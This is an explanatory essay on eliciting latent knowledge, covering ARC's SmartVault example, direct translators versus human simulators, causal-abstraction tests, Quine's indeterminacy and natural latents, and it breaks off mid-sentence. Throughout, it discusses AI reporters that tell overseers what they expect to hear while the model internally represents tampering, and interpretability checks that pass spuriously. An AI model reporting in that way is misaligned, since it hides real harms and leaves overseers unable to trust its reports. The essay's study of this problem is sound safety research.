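# Translating a model's internal concepts into human terms, and why it may get harder as models grow

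## What has to be translated, and the two ways a model can answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report facts that it represents internally but that its output does not show. The problem arises with neural networks that learn by prediction. Engineers train such a network on a large body of text, video or sensor readings, adjusting its parameters until it predicts well, but they don't specify which features of the world it should track. The network develops whatever internal variables make its predictions accurate, and some of these may represent things that a person looking at the same data would miss.

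A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Whatever the network has inferred about a situation is somewhere in those numbers, but people can't read it directly. A world-model is the set of variables and relations that a person or a model uses to represent what is happening. A person's world-model contains diamonds, rooms and thieves, while a network's may contain something quite different, which is called an ontology mismatch. Translation means using the activations to produce an answer in the concepts people use.

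The people questioning a model may have the same data it does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera and laser range-finder readings to a human operator. The operator can't interpret a cloud of laser points, so the drone may have much better estimates of the size and distance of nearby objects.

### The SmartVault

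The standard example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. The SmartVault has so many sensors and actuators, combined in such complicated ways, that the owner cannot operate it and leaves the job to an AI.

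The core of this AI is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People watch some of these predicted videos and judge whether things look all right. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video scores well.

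The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions, but that also makes it dangerous. One plan keeps the thief out. Another lets the diamond be stolen and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, and a third shows the camera a picture of the diamond. All three produce the same reassuring footage, so the search has no basis for ranking the first above the others.

Christiano and colleagues would install more cameras, but they don't want to rely on them. A good enough planner may find a way around any set of sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding more is in an arms race with their own security system. They look to the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts that the screen will still show a diamond after the diamond is gone, it could hardly do so reliably without representing, somewhere in its activations, that the camera has stopped showing the room. An owner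 who could get at that fact could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and reject the plan if the answer was no, without needing to know how the tampering worked.

To get at it, they add a reporter, which answers human questions using the predictor's internal state. One can picture the predictor as first computing what will happen in the vault and then turning the result into video. The reporter uses the result of the first step to produce answers instead of video.

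The reporter has to learn from examples, but people can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand. A first approach is to let a weak AI, whose attempts at tampering are obvious on screen, operate the vault. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter trains on their answers. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

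### Bayes nets

How reasonable that hope is depends on what the reporter computes, and thinking about that requires some picture of the predictor's internals. Christiano and colleagues picture them as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities for the second depend on the value of the first.

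A very small one for the vault has three variables: whether a thief takes the diamond, whether the thief fakes the camera feed, and whether the screen shows a diamond. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a theft on 1 night in 100 and that thieves fake the feed in 1 theft out of 50. The screen shows a diamond if the diamond is there or the feed is fake. Following the arrows is easy, because whether there is a theft and whether the feed is fake together determine what the screen shows. Working backward from the screen to the theft is called inference. The screen shows a real diamond on 99 nights in 100 and a faked one on 1 night in 5,000, so somebody who sees a diamond should put the chance of a theft at 0.0002 / 0.9902, or about 1 in 5,000.

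With three variables, this takes a line of arithmetic. With millions, it can be prohibitively hard because the number of combinations grows exponentially, so any practical system would have to approximate.

In ARC's test case, the predictor is a large Bayes net. Some of its variables stand for the first part of the video, the actions and the second part of the video. The others may stand for anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers the rest, and outputs its probabilities for the second part. If it forecasts a diamond on screen because a thief will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to show up in the values of the variables in between. The people who label the data also think in a Bayes net, but with different variables.

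Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network is likely to be this tidy. A trained model may mix rough heuristics, deduction and methods nobody has a name for. Their argument needs only that a predictor could work this way, because they want a training method that succeeds whatever model training produces, including this one. They doubt that messiness would make honest reporting any easier, though they allow that it could change the size at which problems start. For example, a method that works on a pure Bayes net of up to a billion parameters might work on a messy model of up to a trillion. The test case therefore supports a conclusion only about possible models, and we would need measurements to learn how often real ones behave like this.

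### The direct translator and the human simulator

The owner might also ask the reporter where the diamond is. The owner's world-model has a variable for this, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. The translation is still simple. The reporter goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, then gives whichever of the owner's options covers those coordinates. If the coordinates are those of a bag two streets away, the reporter answers "in a robber's pack", whatever the screen shows.

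A reporter that works like this for every question is a direct translator, meaning it maps the predictor's own conclusions into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues give no general recipe for the mapping and do not claim to know that one always exists. They only need cases like this one where the right mapping is clear.

The other reporter, the human simulator, gives the answer a person would reach from the same observations. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part from the predictor, then uses them to run inference in the human Bayes net. In the little net above, it sees a diamond on screen, puts the chance of a theft at 1 in 5,000, and answers that the diamond is safe, without using the predictor's variables for what lies at each position.

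A reporter of this second kind could apply human concepts far more thoroughly than any person has time to and still miss an attack that those concepts can't represent. Direct reasoning is the broader term for answering from the observations in human concepts, without using the predictor's internal conclusions. The human simulator is the main case of it.

The table gives both reporters' answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" for a predictor that gets all four situations right.

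| What happens | Predicted footage | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps the thief out | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it in full view, then tapes a photograph of it over the lens | The theft, then an obvious photograph | No | No | No |
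| A thief fakes the feed without a flaw, then takes the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | None that anyone can trust | No | Yes |

The first and last rows have the same footage. ARC uses a pair of worlds like this in *ELK prize results*, its account of a contest for solutions. The human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds because it works from the same observations.

Training uses only the first three rows. The two reporters have the same loss, the number that measures how far a reporter's answers are from the labels, so the data doesn't determine which of them gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, will find. The problem gets worse if a few cases like the fourth slip into the training set with the label "yes", because the human simulator then fits the data better. It predicts what people would conclude from watching the videos, which is how the labels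 were made.

Friedl and colleagues prove both points formally. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, then every system that performs optimally by that evaluator's standard is a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce the simulator. Their example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say, which can be wrong when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

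The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how probable it is. It also covers only methods that judge systems by their behaviour and have no preference among those that behave equally well in training, so methods that use activations or favour one kind of solution might still work. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the person and the AI have exactly the same variables, with no ontology mismatch, which makes the problem look harder. Even when translation would be trivial, correct labels do not guarantee that a model learns to translate.

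### Where the contrast comes from

The distinction between the two reporters is somewhat older than the vault example. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagined a model that predicts what a person, Alice, will say next. Its predictions can be checked against what Alice says, but what it represents about her thoughts can't be checked in the same way. Training it to give plausible answers about those thoughts might produce what Christiano called the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer it expects the trainers to like best. In 2021 Christiano contrasted this with an intended policy, under which the model puts what it represents about the world into words. For example, if an AI following the intended policy buys a share because it expects a merger, it mentions the merger when somebody asks what is going on.

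At that stage, the danger could still seem limited to models that already predict people for some other purpose and so have a model of their trainers available. Later that year, Christiano dropped this condition in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. A model with alien concepts has to translate them into human ones somehow, and an easy way is to generate the video it expects and infer what, in human terms, could have produced it. This makes the instrumental policy a method of translation, but a bad one, because it reports a cat in the room both when there is a cat and when a hacked camera shows one.

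ARC published its report that December, using the vault example and the names "direct translator" and "human simulator". *ARC's first technical report*, the accompanying announcement, described the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. The report credits researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had already worked on this problem for years under the name "ontology identification".

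### What counts as a failure

According to Christiano and colleagues, a wrong answer from the reporter shows that a training method has failed only if three conditions are met. First, the question must be plain, and the model must have the means to interpret it. If the model can predict how people would answer all sorts of hypothetical questions about the same thing, that is good evidence that it has the means. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong. Third, the model must represent the right answer.

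The first two conditions exclude philosophical disputes as far as possible. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake has stolen it. If someone replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, it is hard to say whether they have stolen it, and ARC leaves such cases aside. A question can have a clear answer even if no variable in the model matches it. Suppose the predictor describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields, and a person asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The answer should be yes, even though every field has changed. If someone has since swapped the chair for a lookalike, the answer is clearly no.

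The third condition distinguishes concealment from ignorance. A thief might fool the predictor as well as the owner, and then even a perfect direct translator would say that the diamond is safe. Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction between truthfulness and honesty. A truthful answer matches the world. ELK is about honesty, which means giving the value that is most probable according to the system's own model and observations.

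It is harder to say when a model represents something. According to Christiano and colleagues, the clearest sign is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while its reporter answers that the event didn't happen. Under their stricter tests, some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact, and that link should improve the model's predictions. On the input in question, the same feature should also make the model's output fit the actual world better than it fits a world where the reporter's answer is true. They treat these signs as strong evidence, not a definition, and rely on human judgement for now. This causes little trouble in a thought experiment, because whoever invents the counterexample also stipulates what the predictor represents. With a trained network, researchers have to show by experiment that it represented the right answer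 at all.

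## What would make a translation correct

Even when a network clearly represents something, we need a standard for judging whether an answer translates it correctly. The network's conclusion and the answer use different sets of concepts, so we can't compare them directly. Shortly before the vault example, Christiano proposed a formal model that precisely distinguishes translating a conclusion from imitating a person.

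### Two world-models and a map

The human world-model is W = (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of histories a person can conceive of. A history is a sequence of events, such as a cat walking into a room and falling asleep. P gives each history a probability, which reflects both how things usually start out (cars are on roads) and how they usually develop (objects mostly obey Newton's laws). Ω is the set of possible observations, such as all possible videos. O maps each history to the observation it would produce.

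The predictor has its own world-model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Both world-models share Ω because they are about the same videos, but the histories in S′ may consist of anything.

A person who sees a video ω and has to answer a question q works out how probable each history is, given that it produced ω, and then gets the answer from those probabilities. Christiano writes the second step as a function called Answer:

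HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

This is what the human simulator computes. The intended answer needs one more object, the correspondence c, which is a map from S′ to S. For each of the predictor's histories, c gives the human history that it amounts to. It might gather small parts into whole objects, or sort plants into the kinds that people have names for. Then:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

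The predictor does the inference in its own terms. Then c translates the result into human terms by adding up the probabilities of all the predictor's histories that correspond to the same human history.

The human simulator also connects the two sets of histories, but by a detour through the video. Christiano calls this indirect map c*:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Several human histories may fit the video that s′ produces, so c* returns a set of probabilities and not a single history.

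Suppose a person assigns probability 0.5 to there being a cat in the room and, independently, probability 0.001 to somebody having faked the camera feed. A faked feed always shows a cat. The person's world-model then has four histories.

| Room | Camera | Probability beforehand | Video | Probability after seeing a cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Working | 0.4995 | Cat | 0.998 |
| Cat | Faked | 0.0005 | Cat | 0.001 |
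| Empty | Working | 0.4995 | Empty room | 0 |
| Empty | Faked | 0.0005 | Cat | 0.001 |

The last column shows each probability divided by 0.5005, the total for the three histories that show a cat. Its first two rows add up to 0.999, so the person is nearly certain that there is a cat.

The predictor has the same video but has detected signs of tampering that a person wouldn't recognize. It assigns probability 0.97 to histories in which the feed is fake and the room is empty, and 0.03 to histories with a cat. Applying c gives the intended answer, 0.03. Applying c* gives 0.999 however the predictor divides its probability among these histories, because they all produce the same video and c* maps each of them to the last column of the table.

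The answer 0.03 is the right translation even if there is a cat in the room, because the error is then in the predictor, not in the translation.

None of this gives a method for finding c. Christiano assumed that the human world-model is rich enough for an intended c to exist, though he expected c to lose some of the predictor's information and perhaps to be very complicated. How safe this assumption is depends on how the predictor's concepts differ from the human's.

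### Lower-level, higher-level and messy concepts

A difference in scale is the easiest to picture. People think about solid objects and fluids, while a predictor might represent only atoms. Here c groups together the vast number of arrangements of atoms that count as a cat on a rug. Christiano and colleagues use such cases as a mental picture and a source of simple examples, though they doubt that real systems will differ from us so deeply about physics.

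A predictor's concepts could also be coarser than ours. The ARC report describes a hypothetical system that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual wants or believes. Its forecast doesn't determine what a particular voter believes. The formal model requires c to be a function that returns one human history, but many human histories fit the same predictor history, so c could at best return probabilities. The system might still predict very well what that voter would say in an interview. A human simulator could use this predicted speech, which is easy to get and looks like an answer.

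Christiano and colleagues worried most about a messier case, in which much of a predictor's computation matches no abstraction that a person would recognize, at any level. They thought it was easier to illustrate this with existing systems than with a made-up story. In 2021, researchers who looked inside large language models could recognize some structures, but there was a lot they could not recognize. The report left open whether those models mostly used human concepts that nobody had deciphered yet, and whether they would become harder to understand as they became more capable than people.

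When the mismatch is one of scale, someone who understood both models could write c down and see that it was correct. A messy mismatch doesn't allow this kind of inspection, so we need another way to judge whether a candidate for c is correct.

### Testing a map by intervening

One difference between c and c* is how they handle small changes in the situation. Suppose the fake feed begins to flicker, or the hacker forgets one of the cameras. c maps these histories to human histories that include tampering, close to the one it gives for the perfect fake. c* maps the perfect fake to "there is a cat" but the flickering one to "somebody has hacked the camera", so a tiny change in the original history produces a huge change in the human one.

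Christiano therefore considered requiring c to respect changes, such as turning the camera a little to the left. Making the change in the predictor's world-model and then applying c should give the same result as applying c first and then making the change in the human world-model.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithms neural networks run, have a test of the same form, called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as:

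τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the detailed system, such as a network, and H is the simpler description, such as an algorithm. An intervention i overrides part of L's computation, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on H. Run gives all the resulting values, and τ translates the values in L into values in H. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) pairs this condition with the requirement that, when nobody intervenes, one can infer all of H's hidden values from L's.

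Geiger and colleagues give a small example. An algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. One variable records whether the first two inputs match, another records whether the last two match, and the output indicates whether these variables agree. A neural network computes the same function, but it uses two units, rather than one, to represent whether the first two inputs match. One unit computes x₁ − x₂ and the other computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. If the inputs match, both units are zero. Otherwise, one of them is positive. So τ translates "these two units are equal" as "the first two inputs match".

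To test τ, we run the network on the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "disagree". We then run it on 0, 1, 1, 0, copy the values of the two units from this run into the first run, and let the first run finish. Its output changes to "agree". The corresponding intervention in the algorithm sets the first variable to "no match". Both variables are now "no match", so the algorithm also outputs "agree". Copying a value from one run into another is called an interchange intervention. For τ to be correct, the network and the algorithm must give the same output after the intervention, whichever inputs we choose for the two runs.

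The indirect map c* fails such a test. Suppose a cat is sitting in front of a working camera. If we intervene on the predictor's world-model to remove the cat and fake the feed so that the video stays the same, then apply c*, we still get a 0.999 probability of a cat. If we instead apply c* first and then remove the cat in the human world-model, we get 0. The correspondence c gives 0 in either order.

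Knowing ω is difficult because it requires knowing which change to the activations amounts to removing the cat, and anyone who knew that would already have much of c. Christiano got stuck here because the only way he found to learn such changes in the predictor's world-model was to carry them over from the human one with c*. Interpretability researchers usually assume an algorithm and train a map until the interventions match, which raises the question of how flexible the map should be allowed to be.

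### Maps that pass too easily

The usual procedure, distributed alignment search, applies a reversible map to the activations in one layer of the network. It swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two inputs, reverses the map, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the map to make the network's outputs match what the algorithm would give after the corresponding swap. The score is the share of swaps in a separate test set for which the outputs match.

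Most researchers allow only rotations. This amounts to assuming that a network stores each concept along straight directions in the space of its activations, which may not be true of every concept. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't demand it either. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network, under five assumptions:

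- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some setting of the activations that produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, the map can compute from them whatever value the algorithm's variable would have had. If every output has some setting of the activations that produces it, the reversed map can send the swapped state to a setting that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, using the network only to pass along the input.

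The experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, the model reads a sentence that introduces two people and stops just before naming the one who receives something from the other. The model has to supply that name. The algorithm being tested has a single variable, which represents the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them. The match was perfect at every size for randomly initialized models, which have had no training. The 410-million-parameter model begins to get the task right around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

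Random weights hold no knowledge of English, so the ability to solve the task must have come from the map. A reporter with enough capacity could likewise answer questions about a vault by recovering the footage from the activations and reasoning about it directly. It would then be reading the predictor's internal state without translating any of the predictor's own conclusions.

There are two reasons not to give up on the test. First, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. A map they tested failed on names that were not in its training data. Second, rotations gave more sensible results. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the quality of the match roughly followed the model's own progress. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to prefer rotations for this reason but say they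 can't justify the preference formally. Researchers who insist on rotations may miss concepts that the network stores in some other way, but without that restriction they may learn nothing about the network.

Philosophers faced a similar problem in defining what it means for a physical system to run a program. Early theories required only that some mapping take the states of the system to the states of the program. Critics showed that, by this definition, far too many systems run far too many programs. According to Geiger and colleagues, David Chalmers influentially replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem about neural networks shows that even this requirement is too weak unless something limits the mappings. Geiger and colleagues think the most promising limits concern whether a mapping generalizes and helps with prediction.

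Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions isn't enough either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment. A language model has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. We add a neuron that is −1 when the subject of the sentence is a man and +1 when it is a woman, and connect it to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. We then choose a direction at 45 degrees to both the neuron and the verb direction, and swap the activations along it between a sentence about a man and one about a woman. The sentences differ by 2 on the useless neuron, so the swap moves the state by 1 along the neuron and by 1 along the verb direction. If this is enough to turn "is" into "are", the model will pass the test for having a rule that women take plural verbs.

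Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that only separates the inputs with one that steers the output, although the model never uses the first to set the second. Using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, they found such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary for a map to be faithful, but not sufficient.

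### Changing one answer and leaving the rest alone

A stricter test also checks whether an intervention changes things it should not affect. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) built such a test in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* They looked inside language models for concepts that people had already defined in an ontology, a formal scheme of categories like those database designers use.

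In one example, the model has to say what kind of thing Amsterdam is, and the researchers replace part of its activations with those from a run about Australia. The answer should change from "city" to "country". But if the question is which country Amsterdam belongs to, the same intervention should leave the answer as "Netherlands". The Cause score measures how often the category changes as it should, the Iso score measures how often other answers stay the same, and the overall score is their average.

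Zhang and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on two tasks. Entity typing means identifying the category a thing belongs to, and subsumption means identifying the broader category a category belongs to. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on subjects the researchers held back from training. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents activations using a few features from a large set, and a subspace is a set of directions found by distributed alignment search.

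| What the intervention copies | Typing: Cause | Typing: Iso | Typing: overall | Subsumption: Cause | Subsumption: Iso | Subsumption: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.584 | 0.210 | 0.397 |
| Individual coordinates | 0.441 | 0.409 | 0.425 | 0.528 | 0.334 | 0.431 |
| A subspace in one layer | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.509 | 0.483 | 0.496 |
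| The same, trained to preserve other answers too | 0.527 | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.496 | 0.530 | 0.513 |
| Subspaces in four adjacent layers (best result) | 0.577 | 0.756 | 0.667 | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.565 |

The overall scores overstate how well the methods work, because the benchmark includes only questions the model answers correctly without intervention. An intervention that did nothing would therefore get 1 for Iso and about 0 for Cause, or 0.5 overall, and several methods score lower than that. But the best ones switch the category more than half the time, with dozens of categories to choose from, so they have clearly found something that influences the answer. However, they can't change it without disturbing other things the model represents about the subject.

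Results also varied by category. Airports, currencies and universities were relatively easy, while food, bodies of water and biological processes were harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the models store a thing's category mixed up with everything else about it, or the methods for finding the category are still too crude. If the first explanation is right, even an everyday human category has no clean counterpart for c to pick out. These are small models, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

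### Whether there is only one correct map

All of these tests assume that there is a correct map, but an argument from logic suggests that there are always many. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns a thing to each name and a set of things, or of pairs of things, to each predicate. Suppose the things are the predictor's internal representations, and the reporter is a dictionary that assigns them to human words. In the intended dictionary, "diamond" refers to whatever represents the diamond. A scrambled dictionary could make "diamond" refer to the representation of an egg and "egg" to that of the diamond, then adjust "is on the pedestal" and every other predicate to match. The same sentences would be true under both dictionaries, so no set of labeled sentences, however large, could rule out the scrambled one.

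By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has an interpretation that makes all of them true. A reporter could therefore work out what its trainers would say and then construct a dictionary that makes those statements true, as long as the predictor has enough distinct states to stand for the objects the statements describe. Training that rewards truth under at least one dictionary would also reward this reporter. It would be as misleading as the human simulator, though in a technical sense it would be translating.

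W. V. O. Quine reached a more radical conclusion about human languages: when rival translations fit equally well, there is no fact, not even a hidden one, about which is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out his two arguments for this. The better-known one begins with a linguist trying to learn an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "undetached part of a rabbit" fits just as well, because where there is a rabbit there is always a part of one. The linguist could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes wouldn't settle it, because the words the linguist takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as".

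This kind of indeterminacy is harmless to a vault owner. If a thief takes the diamond, its undetached parts leave with it, so the answer to "Is the diamond still in the vault?" is no on either translation.

Quine's other, more troubling argument is that two theories can agree about everything observable and still disagree about the rest. A linguist who has matched up all the sentences about observable events could then credit the speaker with either theory, even though some sentences would be true in one and false in the other. Similarly, the direct translator and the human simulator agree about everything on the screen but disagree about whether the diamond is there.

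Noam Chomsky objected that this is only the familiar point that evidence never settles a theory, and nobody concludes from that point that there are no facts about tables. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because the choice between translations stays open even after we have settled on a theory of the physical world. Other critics pointed out that if Quine were right, people wouldn't know what they themselves mean. Quine still accepted that translation works in practice. The linguist picks "rabbit" because that translation lets them see the speaker as a reasonable person they can talk to.

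Quine's arguments depend on the premise that there is nothing to meaning beyond what people are disposed to say and do in observable circumstances. That premise does not carry over to neural networks. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can record and change any part of a network's computation, limited only by the computing power their tools need. If a predictor distinguishes a real diamond from a perfect fake, its activations will differ even though the footage does not. So a translation can be right or wrong about something beyond observable behavior. But access to the activations doesn't remove the ambiguity on its own. The theorem about unrestricted maps assumes complete access, and every algorithm still qualifies as a description of the network.

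### Natural latents

Another way to narrow the possibilities is to ask which concepts would survive translation into any reasonable world-model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from Quine's problem and proves a theorem about this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a model of the same environment. Here, Alice is the person and Bob is the predictor. Each model contains latent variables, which are quantities the agent infers rather than observes. The theorem concerns when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. If it is, a map like c exists for that concept.

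The theorem assumes that the environment has two observable parts, X₁ and X₂, and that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything that can happen in them. It also assumes mediation, meaning that each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the parts. Once an agent knows that variable's value, learning about X₁ doesn't help it predict X₂. For example, early rolls of a loaded die help to predict later ones only because they reveal how the die is loaded, so somebody who already knows that gains nothing from seeing them.

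Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that its value can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It can be measured from any sizable portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion do not help predict the details of another some distance away.

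The proof uses the fact that Bob's variable accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. It must therefore determine whatever they have in common, and this includes Alice's variable, because hers can be read from either part. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to get it from each part alone, which is what redundancy means.

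The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this. The two results will usually agree, but may differ if the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the bias leaves about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. So a person who only asks which side a coin favors can get a nearly certain answer from a model that represents only the exact bias.

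If two variables are both natural latents over the same parts of the world, each determines the other, so they carry the same information. The ambiguity Quine described would remain, since "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" would also carry the same information, but it would not change the answer to a question about whether something is there.

Wentworth and Lorell think shared concepts are common in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already have good candidates for the meaning. Researchers find interpretable structure inside neural networks, and can often merge separately trained networks into one that works. This is evidence that minds and models tend to form similar concepts, but the theorem doesn't show that they must.

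The guarantee has gaps where it matters most for the vault. A given pair of observables may have no natural latent, and it has an exact one only if some quantity can be computed from either observable alone and the two are otherwise unrelated. A flawless fake also breaks redundancy, because no part of the footage reveals whether the diamond is there. One could let X₁ and X₂ be things inside the vault rather than on the screen, but then Alice and Bob would already need to agree on what those things are, which is part of the problem they are trying to solve. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same forecasts, whereas a predictor is useful because it forecasts better than people do.

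Even where the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees translation only in principle. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, which is hard. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the function from Bob's variable to Alice's may be, or how long it takes to compute. If Bob stored the temperature of the gas in encrypted form, the conditions would still be met and Alice's temperature would still be a function of Bob's variable, but she would have to break the encryption to compute it.

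## Why translation can cost more than reasoning directly in human terms

A correct map from a predictor's concepts to human ones may exist but require a lot of computation, and that may determine which reporter a developer ends up with. The labels can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, and the theorem Friedl and colleagues proved covers only training methods that aren't biased toward either one. Real methods usually are biased toward some solutions, and the obvious bias to hope for is toward those that need little computation.

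Developers can build one in with a regularizer, a penalty added to the loss:

total = error on the labeled questions + λ × cost of the reporter

λ sets the weight of the penalty. If two reporters both make no errors on the labels, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total for any λ above zero.

One measure of a reporter's complexity is the number of bits in the shortest file from which someone who already has the predictor could rebuild the reporter. Developers use rougher measures in practice. Christiano and colleagues write the penalty as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, and mention stopping training early as another way to favor simple solutions. They leave the choice open because they expect the same counterexample to defeat essentially all such measures.

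### Why translation looks cheaper

To determine whether the diamond is on the pedestal, a translator needs one rule for identifying diamonds among the predictor's variables and another for identifying the pedestal. It needs no knowledge of thieves, because the predictor has already computed what the thief will do. A simulator has only the footage, which it can't interpret without knowing that diamonds don't vanish by themselves, that cameras usually show what is in front of them, and that people sometimes tape photographs over lenses. It therefore has to contain the human concepts, the relations among them and a procedure for inference.

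Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for one precise question, such as which locations contain diamonds. The translator's advantage should be greatest in this case, because it needs only a few concepts. The simulator still needs the entire human model, since almost anything a person knows might be relevant to what happened to the diamond. Even one trustworthy reporter of this kind would be useful, because developers could require a more general reporter's answers to match its answers.

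### How the translator can become longer

In the counterexample, a simulator has to be long enough to specify the human model, a way of doing inference in it, and a way of getting the video out of the predictor. The first two don't depend on the predictor, and the third stays easy however large the predictor is, because the predictor outputs video. But a translator's rules refer to the predictor's own variables, so they may get longer as the predictor gets bigger.

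Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as a collection of solid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which bodies are people. If the predictor represents only molecules, the translator also needs a rule for which molecules make up a body. It needs another rule to identify molecules if the predictor represents only atoms, and yet another to identify atoms if the predictor represents only fields. However the predictor represents the room, the simulator counts the people in the same video. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on the translator's length, so for a large enough predictor the translator could be longer than the simulator, even for this one question.

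They point out that the physical world has only finite complexity, so nobody could keep adding layers forever. They also think a mismatch about physics would be unusually easy to resolve, because scientists could track how the new structures implement the old ones.

Another reason to doubt that layers of physics would make translation very long is that each lower layer multiplies the number of variables but adds only one set of rules. A person contains more than 10²⁷ atoms, but one set of rules for grouping atoms into molecules covers all of them. Moving from molecules to atoms therefore gives the predictor many more variables to handle, while the translator needs only one more set of rules.

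A translator becomes long only if it needs many definitions that have little in common. Suppose a predictor has no general representation of a diamond, only thousands of fragments that each help predict a certain kind of footage in a certain light. Some of these fragments also respond to ice or cut glass. The translator would need a rule for each fragment and a list of exceptions, and making the predictor larger might add more of both.

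In the worst case, the translation is more complex than the predictor. A reporter that complex could produce the structure researchers are looking for even if the predictor lacks it, just as the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained could find an algorithm in a random network. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought translation might already be quite complex for existing models, but they based this on how complicated the models looked inside rather than on a measurement.

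### Specifying the map or the human world-model

Earlier that year, Christiano had compared the two lengths in terms of the formal model, in which W is the human world-model, W′ is the predictor's, and c is the correspondence between them. Both reporters rely on W′ and on the function that turns probabilities over human histories into answers. Beyond that, the translator has to specify c and the simulator has to specify W. The comparison is therefore roughly between

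length of c, given W′

and

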